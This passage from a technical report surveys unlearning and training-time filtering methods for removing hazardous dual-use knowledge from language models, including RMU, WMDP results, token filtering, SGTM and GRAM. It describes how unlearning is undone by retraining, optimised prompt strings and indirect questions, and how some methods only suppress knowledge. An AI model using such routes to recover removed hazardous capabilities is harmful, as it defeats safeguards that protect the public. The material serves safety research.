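L_forget is high while the model still performs well on the forget set, and L_retain rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. The weight α sets how much importance the developer gives to preserving performance on the retain set.

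The simplest forget loss comes from gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse and makes every token of the forget set less probable. A probability can always go lower, so the method has no natural stopping point. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reversed updates also disrupt unrelated knowledge.

By trying several values of α, the developer gets a trade-off curve. Here is an invented one, for four-choice tests on which guessing scores 25 per cent:

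| α | Hazardous test | Benign test |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | 55% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 57% |
| 1 | 27% | 42% |

Lowering the score on the hazardous test to 35 per cent reduces benign performance by 3 points, and lowering it close to guessing reduces benign performance by 18. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) summarises curves like this by the area under them, so that a method can't look good just because someone picked a convenient α.

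A curve of this kind depends on the pair of capabilities, the algorithm and the two sets of data, so any of them could cause a bad curve.

### RMU and the WMDP test

The best-known attempt to unlearn hazardous knowledge comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover material close to hazardous knowledge, so that the test itself reveals little of it. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, though one with a high score may still be unable to use what it knows.

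The same paper introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on a model's activations instead of its answers. It has four steps:

1. Pick one layer of the model and a random direction u in that layer's activations.
2. Run text from the forget set through the model. For each activation h, add a penalty of |h − c·u|², where c is a fixed number. This is the forget loss, and it pulls every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point.
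3. Run text from the retain set through both the model and an untouched copy. Add a penalty of |h − h₀|², where h₀ is the copy's activation. This is the retain loss, and it holds ordinary text where it was.
4. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the weighted sum of the penalties.

Later layers then receive noise when the text is hazardous and their usual input when it isn't. The results below are dated, since the models are far behind current ones, but researchers still use both the test and the method as reference points. MMLU is a general test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects.

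| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while scores on general knowledge fell by 1 or 2 points. From these results alone, a developer would conclude that the two are separable with little loss of general knowledge.

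But Li and colleagues also broke the MMLU results down by subject. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up well, while scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what they had removed, dropped greatly. An average over 57 subjects can easily hide such drops, because if subjects count equally, two of them can lose 30 points each and the average falls by only about 1.

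The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page proposes keeping the unrestricted model available to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, for the dual-use knowledge that unlearning removes. That may be sensible policy, but it implies that the restricted model has lost something these users need.

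### What the retain set leaves out

RMU's retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Nothing in the method's setup distinguished introductory virology from dangerous virology, and Li and colleagues attribute the damage to this. They had collected benign biology and computing texts to use as the retain set, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because similar text tended to reteach the model what it had just unlearned. This hints that the benign and dangerous knowledge are entangled, though the evidence comes from only one method.

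The problem shows up in a third collection, the adjacent set, which contains benign material close to the forget set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds graded adjacent sets around four topics, one of which is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The closest questions are about the shuttle's earlier flights. More distant ones cover the Columbia disaster, then unrelated accidents and space missions. Some share only a word with the topic ("Challenger Deep", an ocean trench) or only a sentence pattern ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish?").

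Researchers first made a small Llama model forget the Challenger disaster, using training data modelled on an earlier benchmark. One method, JensUn, raised the model's general knowledge score from 86 to 88 per cent but cut its score on other facts about the shuttle from 44 per cent to zero. Several models could no longer say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", because the word had appeared in the training data only as something to forget.

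Then they changed the data but kept the algorithms the same. The new retain set included adjacent material, and they tested on questions the model had not seen in training.

| Method | Topic facts still known, old data | Topic facts still known, new data | Retained knowledge, old data | Retained knowledge, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
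| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term. When it was run on the old data, the model lost more than half of its retained knowledge. On the new data, the model forgot more of the target facts and lost about 6 points of retained knowledge. The model and the facts were the same in both runs, so most of the earlier loss, which looked like severe entanglement, can't have come from the facts themselves. Peleg and colleagues say that the retain set defines the effective forget set.

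These are facts about one event. A retain set can hardly list everything worth keeping about a field such as virology, but anyone who reports that a benign capability survived unlearning, or was lost because of it, should say whether the retain set included that capability.

### Harmful and benign uses of one concept

Adjacent sets measure closeness by topic. In disputes about dual use the topic is often identical and only the purpose differs. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, published in August, built 2,583 pairs of questions and answers around 68 concepts such as encryption, automation and social engineering. One member of each pair uses the concept harmfully and the other benignly. They fine-tuned models on both halves, applied an unlearning method to the harmful half, and had another model rate the answers:

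separation = helpfulness on benign questions − harmfulness on harmful questions

Both ratings run from 0 to 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0 − 0, and one that helps with everything scores 1 − 1, so neither gets any credit. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
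| …then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| …then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| …then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| …then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Every method made the model less harmful but also somewhat less helpful. None came near the model that was never trained on the harmful half. That model, in the last row, matters most for the separability claim because it shows that weights giving a separation of 0.62 exist for this network, even though the unlearning methods didn't find them.

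The concepts that separated well varied more between models than between methods. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. If entanglement were a fixed property of a concept, we would expect the same concepts to be hard to separate in every model.

It is less clear how much of this concerns capability. The original Llama model scored 0.08 for harmfulness before unlearning, presumably because it refused, so a change in willingness to answer could explain much of what followed. Kale and Harris describe their evaluation as mainly behavioural. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5, a newer model, wrote the benign ones, so an unlearning method could partly distinguish the two halves of the data by style. Kale and Harris also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism,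 which worry developers most.

### Is entanglement built into transformers?

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) makes a much stronger claim, calling dual-use entanglement "an intrinsic geometric property of transformer representations". Transformers are the design behind almost all current language models. Ronchetti gives three reasons: harmful and benign texts in the same field share vocabulary and syntax, early layers represent them in similar ways, and superposition makes unrelated features share neurons.

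All three are plausible reasons for overlap in a trained model, but none makes the overlap intrinsic. The vocabulary comes from the training data, and feature overlap also depends partly on training, as Miller and colleagues' results with a retrained Gemma model suggest. The paper states the claim in its introduction but doesn't test it. Ronchetti adds that the "boundary" between harmful and benign reflects how the prompts were written, not a measured distance in the activations.

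The method that follows actually assumes that separation is possible. Ronchetti ran benign questions through a model, recorded the activations entering certain layers, and found the few directions that hold most of their variance. Call these directions V. The layer's weights W then change so that an activation h produces

W·h + ΔW·(I − VVᵀ)·h

The bracket removes the part of h that lies along V. If a benign activation lies entirely along V, nothing remains for the update ΔW to act on, and the layer's output does not change. The method uses hazardous text to choose ΔW.

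In the last quarter of the layers, 95 per cent of the benign variance fitted into 8 per cent of the dimensions. Ronchetti takes this to mean that there is plenty of room left for unlearning, but counting free dimensions doesn't show whether the hazardous capability lies in them. The 8 per cent also depends on the sample. Elsewhere in the same models, the protected share grew from 4 per cent with 10 benign questions to 27 per cent with 500.

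In Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent. The model still didn't refuse any benign requests, though this measure wouldn't detect worse answers. Accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions barely changed, from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused to begin with, hardly changed. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers models towards refusing, which in this report's terms is a change of propensity.

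Where hazardous knowledge did fall, general knowledge fell with it. These are the scores of Granite-4.2-3B under a one-step version of the method:

| Benign variance protected | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 38.4% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 36.0% | 47.9% |
| 95% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| 90% | 28.7% | 35.0% |

This trade-off curve is real and terrible, but it doesn't prove entanglement. The protected directions came from benign questions about dual-use concepts, while MMLU mostly tests other subjects, such as law and history, which the method did not protect. As with RMU and virology, the model lost capabilities that the method had not been set up to preserve.

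### Suppression and removal

A method can score low on the forget set by suppressing knowledge without removing it, although a low score has so far counted as forgetting. *K-Bench* (2026) warns of such suppression in methods that leave the weights unchanged.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

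I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one thing helps in predicting another. So had the answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning would be no different in any predictable way. Somebody who could read the weights perfectly would still have to guess.

Nobody can calculate this for a language model. The usual ideal is to compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forget set, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls that infeasible for modern models. Researchers fall back on relearning tests, in which they train the unlearned model a little and measure how fast the knowledge returns. The obvious objection is that training the model on the forgotten facts teaches it those facts.

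Deeb and Roger's answer was to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. They unlearned a whole set, split it into parts T and V that have nothing to do with each other, retrained on T, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V, unlearned model ÷ accuracy on V, original model

with both models having had the same retraining. Learning when one event happened shouldn't reveal when an unrelated one did. If accuracy on V comes back anyway, the knowledge was probably still there, and training on T had undone a general habit of hiding it.

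"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned included the years of twentieth-century events and a version of the WMDP hazardous-knowledge benchmark without overlapping questions. When the facts had been learned in pretraining, fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of them recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on the others.

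The exception was invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent accuracy with the same retraining, so those two methods must have removed most of the knowledge. This raises a doubt about benchmarks that plant knowledge and then remove it, such as ConceptGuard, because planted knowledge may be easier to remove than the knowledge developers worry about.

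When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's score on retained knowledge fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered the forgotten years. They often saw the same result when they dropped the retain loss entirely. The facts were still in the model despite heavy damage to its other knowledge, so the need to protect entangled benign knowledge can't be what stopped these methods from removing them.

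The test can't prove that a method removed the facts, because the method might have hidden each one in a different way, so that uncovering some wouldn't uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger say they couldn't apply it to a skill such as coding, where training on almost anything helps with everything else. This is an important limitation because most arguments about dual-use capabilities are about skills.

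### When the test is the teacher

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, doubt many of the findings that unlearning is shallow. They used TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors, to train and test Phi-1.5. The model was released before TOFU was written, so it couldn't have known the answers. After they trained it on questions about some of the invented authors, its accuracy on questions about the others improved significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn, so a rise in accuracy after retraining doesn't necessarily mean that the model has recovered old knowledge.

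A prompt can also give a model answers it didn't know. Some evaluators use a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information such a string could carry. Specifying one of four answers takes 2 bits, so specifying the right answers to 55 per cent of some 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. This estimate shows only that the string might contain the answers. But in a separate experiment, they optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test and gave it to the ordinary version of that model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

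The format of the question also matters. With one such string, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent on WMDP biology when it had to pick a letter, and 26.3 per cent when it had to write out the answer. The string may have restored the model's knowledge, or only its ability to pick the right letter.

These criticisms don't apply to every relearning result. Feng and colleagues themselves report that Łucki and colleagues (2024) retrained an RMU model on five examples from the retain set, and its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, against 64.4 before unlearning. Five examples can't have taught it the answers to over a thousand questions, though the letter problem may apply. Deeb and Roger address the complaint about re-teaching more directly by using independent facts. However, their cleanest control used the invented birthdays, and there is no comparable model trained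 without any information about the twentieth century.

Peleg and colleagues found another way to recover unlearned facts, which needs no training. After RMU on the old data, they recovered only 4 per cent of the Challenger facts by asking directly. Adding indirect questions that didn't name the disaster raised this to 80 per cent. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others. Rewording or translating a question adds very little information, so the test itself is unlikely to explain these failures.

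### Rebuilding a deleted conclusion

Some critics argue that removing dangerous knowledge from a model must fail whatever the algorithm. Suppose a model has learned A and B, which together imply C, and C is the dangerous part. If the developer deletes C, the model can infer it again. To prevent this, the developer can delete A or B, which may have good uses, or damage the model's ability to reason, which makes the model useless. The developer can also try to train the model to reason normally except when A and B would lead to C, but a network is unlikely to learn such a strange and specific exception robustly.

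Barez and colleagues argue that a fact may be fairly localised, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model might therefore rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts.

The argument is sound for skills and for well-connected knowledge, where many routes lead to the same conclusion, and it gets stronger as models get better at reasoning. But it gives no reason to think that isolated facts are impossible to remove. Nothing else a model knows implies a phone number, a random birthday, or that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949, so the model has no premises from which to rebuild these facts.

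Even there, removing C means losing other knowledge too. If C follows from A and B, and also from D and E, the developer has to break both routes, but she can remove the less useful premise from each. Perhaps A is useful to every doctor and B to almost nobody. She then loses only B and the less useful of D and E. Long derivations are also unreliable. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes five steps in a row about 59 per cent of the time, unless it can check its work. So the critic has to show that every route depends on knowledge too useful to lose, which will be true only in some fields.

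The failures described above don't support the argument either. Deeb and Roger chose facts that nobody could infer, and the facts came back anyway. The indirect questions about Challenger required the model to work out which disaster was meant, but it couldn't have deduced that the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, so it must have stored the number all along. Current methods fail earlier than the argument describes, because they don't delete C.

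### Shared structure or a crude method

If unlearning bioweapons knowledge also removes a model's knowledge of virology, the model may have stored the two together, or the unlearning algorithm may have been too imprecise to remove one without the other.

There is some evidence for shared structure. Unlearning tends to damage closely related knowledge, and the 2025 survey cites a finding that forget data resembling the model's training data is quicker to unlearn, but that unlearning it severely harms the model's general usefulness. We would expect both results if related knowledge shares parts of the network, but they would also follow from aiming a broad method at the right area.

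It is easier to show that the algorithms cause some of the side effects. In Li and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, SSD lowered the model's MMLU score by 17 points and left its hazardous biology score at 50 per cent. RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1 point and brought the hazardous biology score down to 31 per cent. Both methods were applied to the same network, so its structure can't explain why SSD did much more damage while removing much less hazardous knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU too, for disturbing activations without regard to which features they carry, even where hazardous and benign knowledge overlap.

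In principle, the damage done by one unlearning method sets an upper limit on how much removing one capability must damage another. If a method removes A and B loses 10 points, then the unavoidable loss is at most 10 points. A better method can lower this limit, but the damage done by bad methods doesn't show that any loss is unavoidable.

Even this upper bound holds only if the method removed A. RMU left the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so there was little reason to expect much damage to benign capabilities, and its drop of 1 or 2 points on MMLU doesn't establish a low bound. Small side effects are therefore as hard to interpret as large ones. Researchers could learn more by holding the algorithm fixed and changing how entangled the knowledge is, as Wu and colleagues did by varying only how the training text grouped facts together.

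## Can training keep a harmful and a benign capability apart?

Unlearning starts with a network that already has the unwanted knowledge. A developer can also control what the network learns in the first place. The simplest way is data filtering, which removes hazardous text from the training data before the model is trained.

A filtered model is a useful reference case because it can't contain a suppressed capability that it never learned. If it does well on a benign task and badly on a harmful one, even after some retraining, the two capabilities can't be identical. Researchers judge most other methods by how close they come to this result.

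### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. It keeps the more than 90 per cent of documents that contain too few of these terms to raise concern, and flags the rest. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then removes the flagged documents it rates as hazardous. In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the total. In a shorter final phase with more specialist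 text, they compared the word list alone, which removed 9.4 per cent, with the two-stage filter, which removed 5.0 per cent. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these questions, far above chance, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without being shown the others.

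In that version, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models trained with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in abilities outside biology.

The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology text through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the circuit-breaking models withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, so circuit breaking must have only suppressed the knowledge.

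O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not a lot. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They expect getting good training data to be harder than running more steps, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

It is less clear how much benign biology the model kept. The test covered school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can lack hazardous biology and keep its general knowledge, but not how much useful knowledge a virologist using the model would lose.

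The filter's mistakes would also cause some of any such loss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when a classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it. When given the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, they did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Filtering had separated hazardous knowledge from benign knowledge, but the models still used the same ability to read scientific text for both. Circuit breaking impaired this use of supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination of them withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Anyone with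 the abstract could easily answer the questions, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could carry out a long hazardous task from many papers.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is an imprecise way to keep a capability out of a model. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents, but some of them quoted a sentence or two of French, and people could later get the model to produce basic French. A filter that keeps documents that are mostly benign may let in a harmful capability the same way, while one that rejects every document with a hazardous sentence also discards a lot of useful text.

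Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related capability to preserve, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier uses the surrounding text, because "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a blank placeholder.

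For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. Rathi and Radford measured the medical loss by estimating how much computation an ordinary model would have needed to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with placeholders, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computation they had used. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

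On two sets of medical examination questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. In free-form answers, they still used medical words but almost never correctly, as in "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not lower them in other sciences or the humanities.

That slight fall might mean that medicine and biology share some knowledge, or only that the classifier mislabelled some biology. The method also can't catch everything that supports a capability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects tokens containing medical knowledge, while some non-medical text may also improve a model's medical ability.

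Token filtering was also harder to undo by retraining. In the largest model, restoring ordinary performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method that misdirects activations. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

The researchers also trained the models to refuse medical questions. After the same training, the placeholder model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. However, filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filters out a whole field may find it hard to make the model answer some questions within that field and refuse others.

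### Confining the material to part of the network

A filter misses hazardous passages that aren't labelled, and the model learns from them like any other text. Gradient routing can get around this problem by letting chosen data update only chosen parameters. A developer can then concentrate what the model learns about a subject in one part of the network and delete that part afterwards.

Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Before training, they reserve a small piece of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their larger experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in the MLP block. What happens next depends on the label of the text:

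| Text | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | Active, and learn | Active, but do not learn |
| Labelled wanted | Switched off | Active, and learn |
| Unlabelled | Active, and learn | Active, and learn |

Training normally calculates a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of its next adjustment. For unwanted text, SGTM sets the gradients of the unreserved parameters to zero, so only the reserved parameters are adjusted. For text labelled "wanted", it switches the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Most of the benign text is unlabelled. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

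Gradient routing relies on a process called absorption to limit how widely unlabelled hazardous text affects the network. Once training on labelled passages has made the reserved parameters good at a subject, the network uses them whenever that subject comes up, so the gradients from an unlabelled passage on the subject mostly update those same parameters.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model with 64 million parameters that they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They fed the trained model single passages without labels and measured

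relative update = |gradient| ÷ |parameters|

for each part of the network. Spanish passages mainly moved the reserved parameters, and English passages mainly moved the others. But the unreserved parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.007. For a filter it would be 1, since every passage the filter misses has its full effect on the model. Leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the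 Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

This weakened the model's English. When 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model's English at the end of training was about as good as a filtered model's 80 per cent of the way through. Two languages are also relatively easy to keep apart, because they share relatively few words.

In a second, harder experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using imperfect topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the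 neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. SGTM needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

The weak filter removed only biology articles, but the model trained with it was worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained with no filter. The biology articles had evidently been helping with those subjects, so part of the decline in performance may come from entanglement between the subjects and not from mistakes in the labels.

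The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as the unfiltered model:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as many steps as RMU, though no more than strict filtering. The original data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million is about two-thirds of the biology an ordinary model would have read. The SGTM model was apparently relearning much of the subject, whereas RMU had mostly hidden it. SGTM might have been slower partly because the model was weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues started from an undertrained filtered model with the same general performance, the later stages of recovery looked much like those of the weak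 filter.

### Modules with an off switch

SGTM gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the subject and one without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small removable module for each subject to every layer. The output of a layer is

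h_out = E_1(h_in) + m_2 E_2(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E_1 is the core, which is always on, E_2 to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module are both active, and the module always learns. The core learns only some of the time. In the main experiment with realistic data it did so for half of these batches. A developer who lowers that share isolates the subject better, but the model may be less good at it when the module is on.

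To compare subjects and model sizes, Roland and colleagues convert each loss, meaning the error in predicting the next token, into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needed to reach this loss) ÷ (steps in the baseline's full run)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the baseline, and 0.4 means it is as good as the baseline was two-fifths of the way through training. The measure can make modest differences in performance look large, because models improve quickly early in training and slowly later. For example, if loss fell in proportion to steps^−0.1, a ratio of 0.5 would correspond to a loss only 7 per cent higher than the baseline's.

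The first test of GRAM used children's stories on 48 topics, with separate modules for four of them. With the module for deadlines turned off, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, while a model trained without such stories scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because most of what helps a model predict a story about a deadline also helps it predict other stories.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four further domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Removing a module reduced performance in its domain about as much as never training on that domain, and general performance stayed close to the baseline. GRAM needed one training run to produce five different models, while data filtering needed five.

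Each of the four modules can be on or off, so a single GRAM model has 16 configurations. Most of the reported tests had at most one module on, but virology performance was just as good with all four on. The main rival method, LoRA, adds small trainable adapters to a frozen model that has seen only general text. LoRA did about as well as GRAM, except that its performance generally fell when the researchers combined adapters.

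GRAM also worked better than filtering or LoRA when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, GRAM's compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both other methods. They attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They also want to know what happens when labelling errors are not random. A real classifier is likely to miss the passages that are hardest to recognise, and a module may absorb those passages least well.

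Removal held up against retraining about as well as filtering did, while retraining mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied to a finished model. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens per domain, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect more data to restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

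They repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each size of 2 billion or more. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between removed and retained domains widened as models grew. Larger models also recovered less from retraining, but the retraining sample stayed the same size while the original training data grew, so it was bound to matter less. Rathi and Radford instead measured how much retraining would fully restore a filtered model, and found that larger models needed less as a share of their original training.

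All the ratios compare a model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues note that bigger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 on virology with its module on and 3.2 with it off, and a large model has 2.4 and 2.8. Turning the module off raises the large model's loss more, but the large model still predicts virology text better than the small model does with its module on. For a regulator who cares whether a model passes some fixed level of danger, this means the risk can go up even as the ratio improves.

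The experiments measure only how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it can complete a task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work, adds that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the largest models. Anthropic has not used the method in its own products and isn't sure it ever will. The summary also leaves open whether some dual-use capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

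The choice of domains leaves that question open too. The cybersecurity module held what the model learned from cybersecurity papers, about both defence and attack. Switching it off separates the field from general knowledge, which helps a developer who wants to give only approved users access to the whole field, but it doesn't separate the field's harmful uses from its benign ones.

In response to an announcement by Roland and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still matter once models could work it out for themselves. One reply was that the developer of a closed model could watch for people feeding it large amounts of virology, and that doing so takes an attacker extra effort. That is a reasonable case for an extra obstacle, but anyone who makes it accepts that the capability may still be obtainable.

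### The same knowledge, more and less entangled

GRAM and SGTM show that training can change where a network stores knowledge of a subject. Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to test whether entanglement causes the side effects of unlearning. Their September 2026 study varied the model and kept the data and algorithm fixed, whereas earlier studies had varied the data or the algorithm.

They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to forget. One model had ordinary training throughout, and the other five used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the steps. They did not delete the reserved parameters afterwards, because they used SGTM only to separate biology from the rest.

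The Variance Entanglement Score and two other measures of distance all indicated that it had done so. Most of the change came between the 40 and 60 per cent models, which split the six models into three that were more entangled and three that were less. As a control, the researchers also measured the distance between general text and subjects adjacent to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. That distance also grew, but only by a quarter to a third as much.

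They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without telling the methods how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent is a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the text to keep while pushing the weights away from their old values. The third method was RMU. The table compares the damage to general text once each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

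| Method | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled group | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | Clear split between the two groups |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times | Error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | One entangled model did as well as the less entangled ones |

RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers. On the adjacent subjects, which none of the methods tried to protect, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. Wybitul and colleagues found the same order for weight divergence, though the error ranges overlapped again, and no clear order for RMU.

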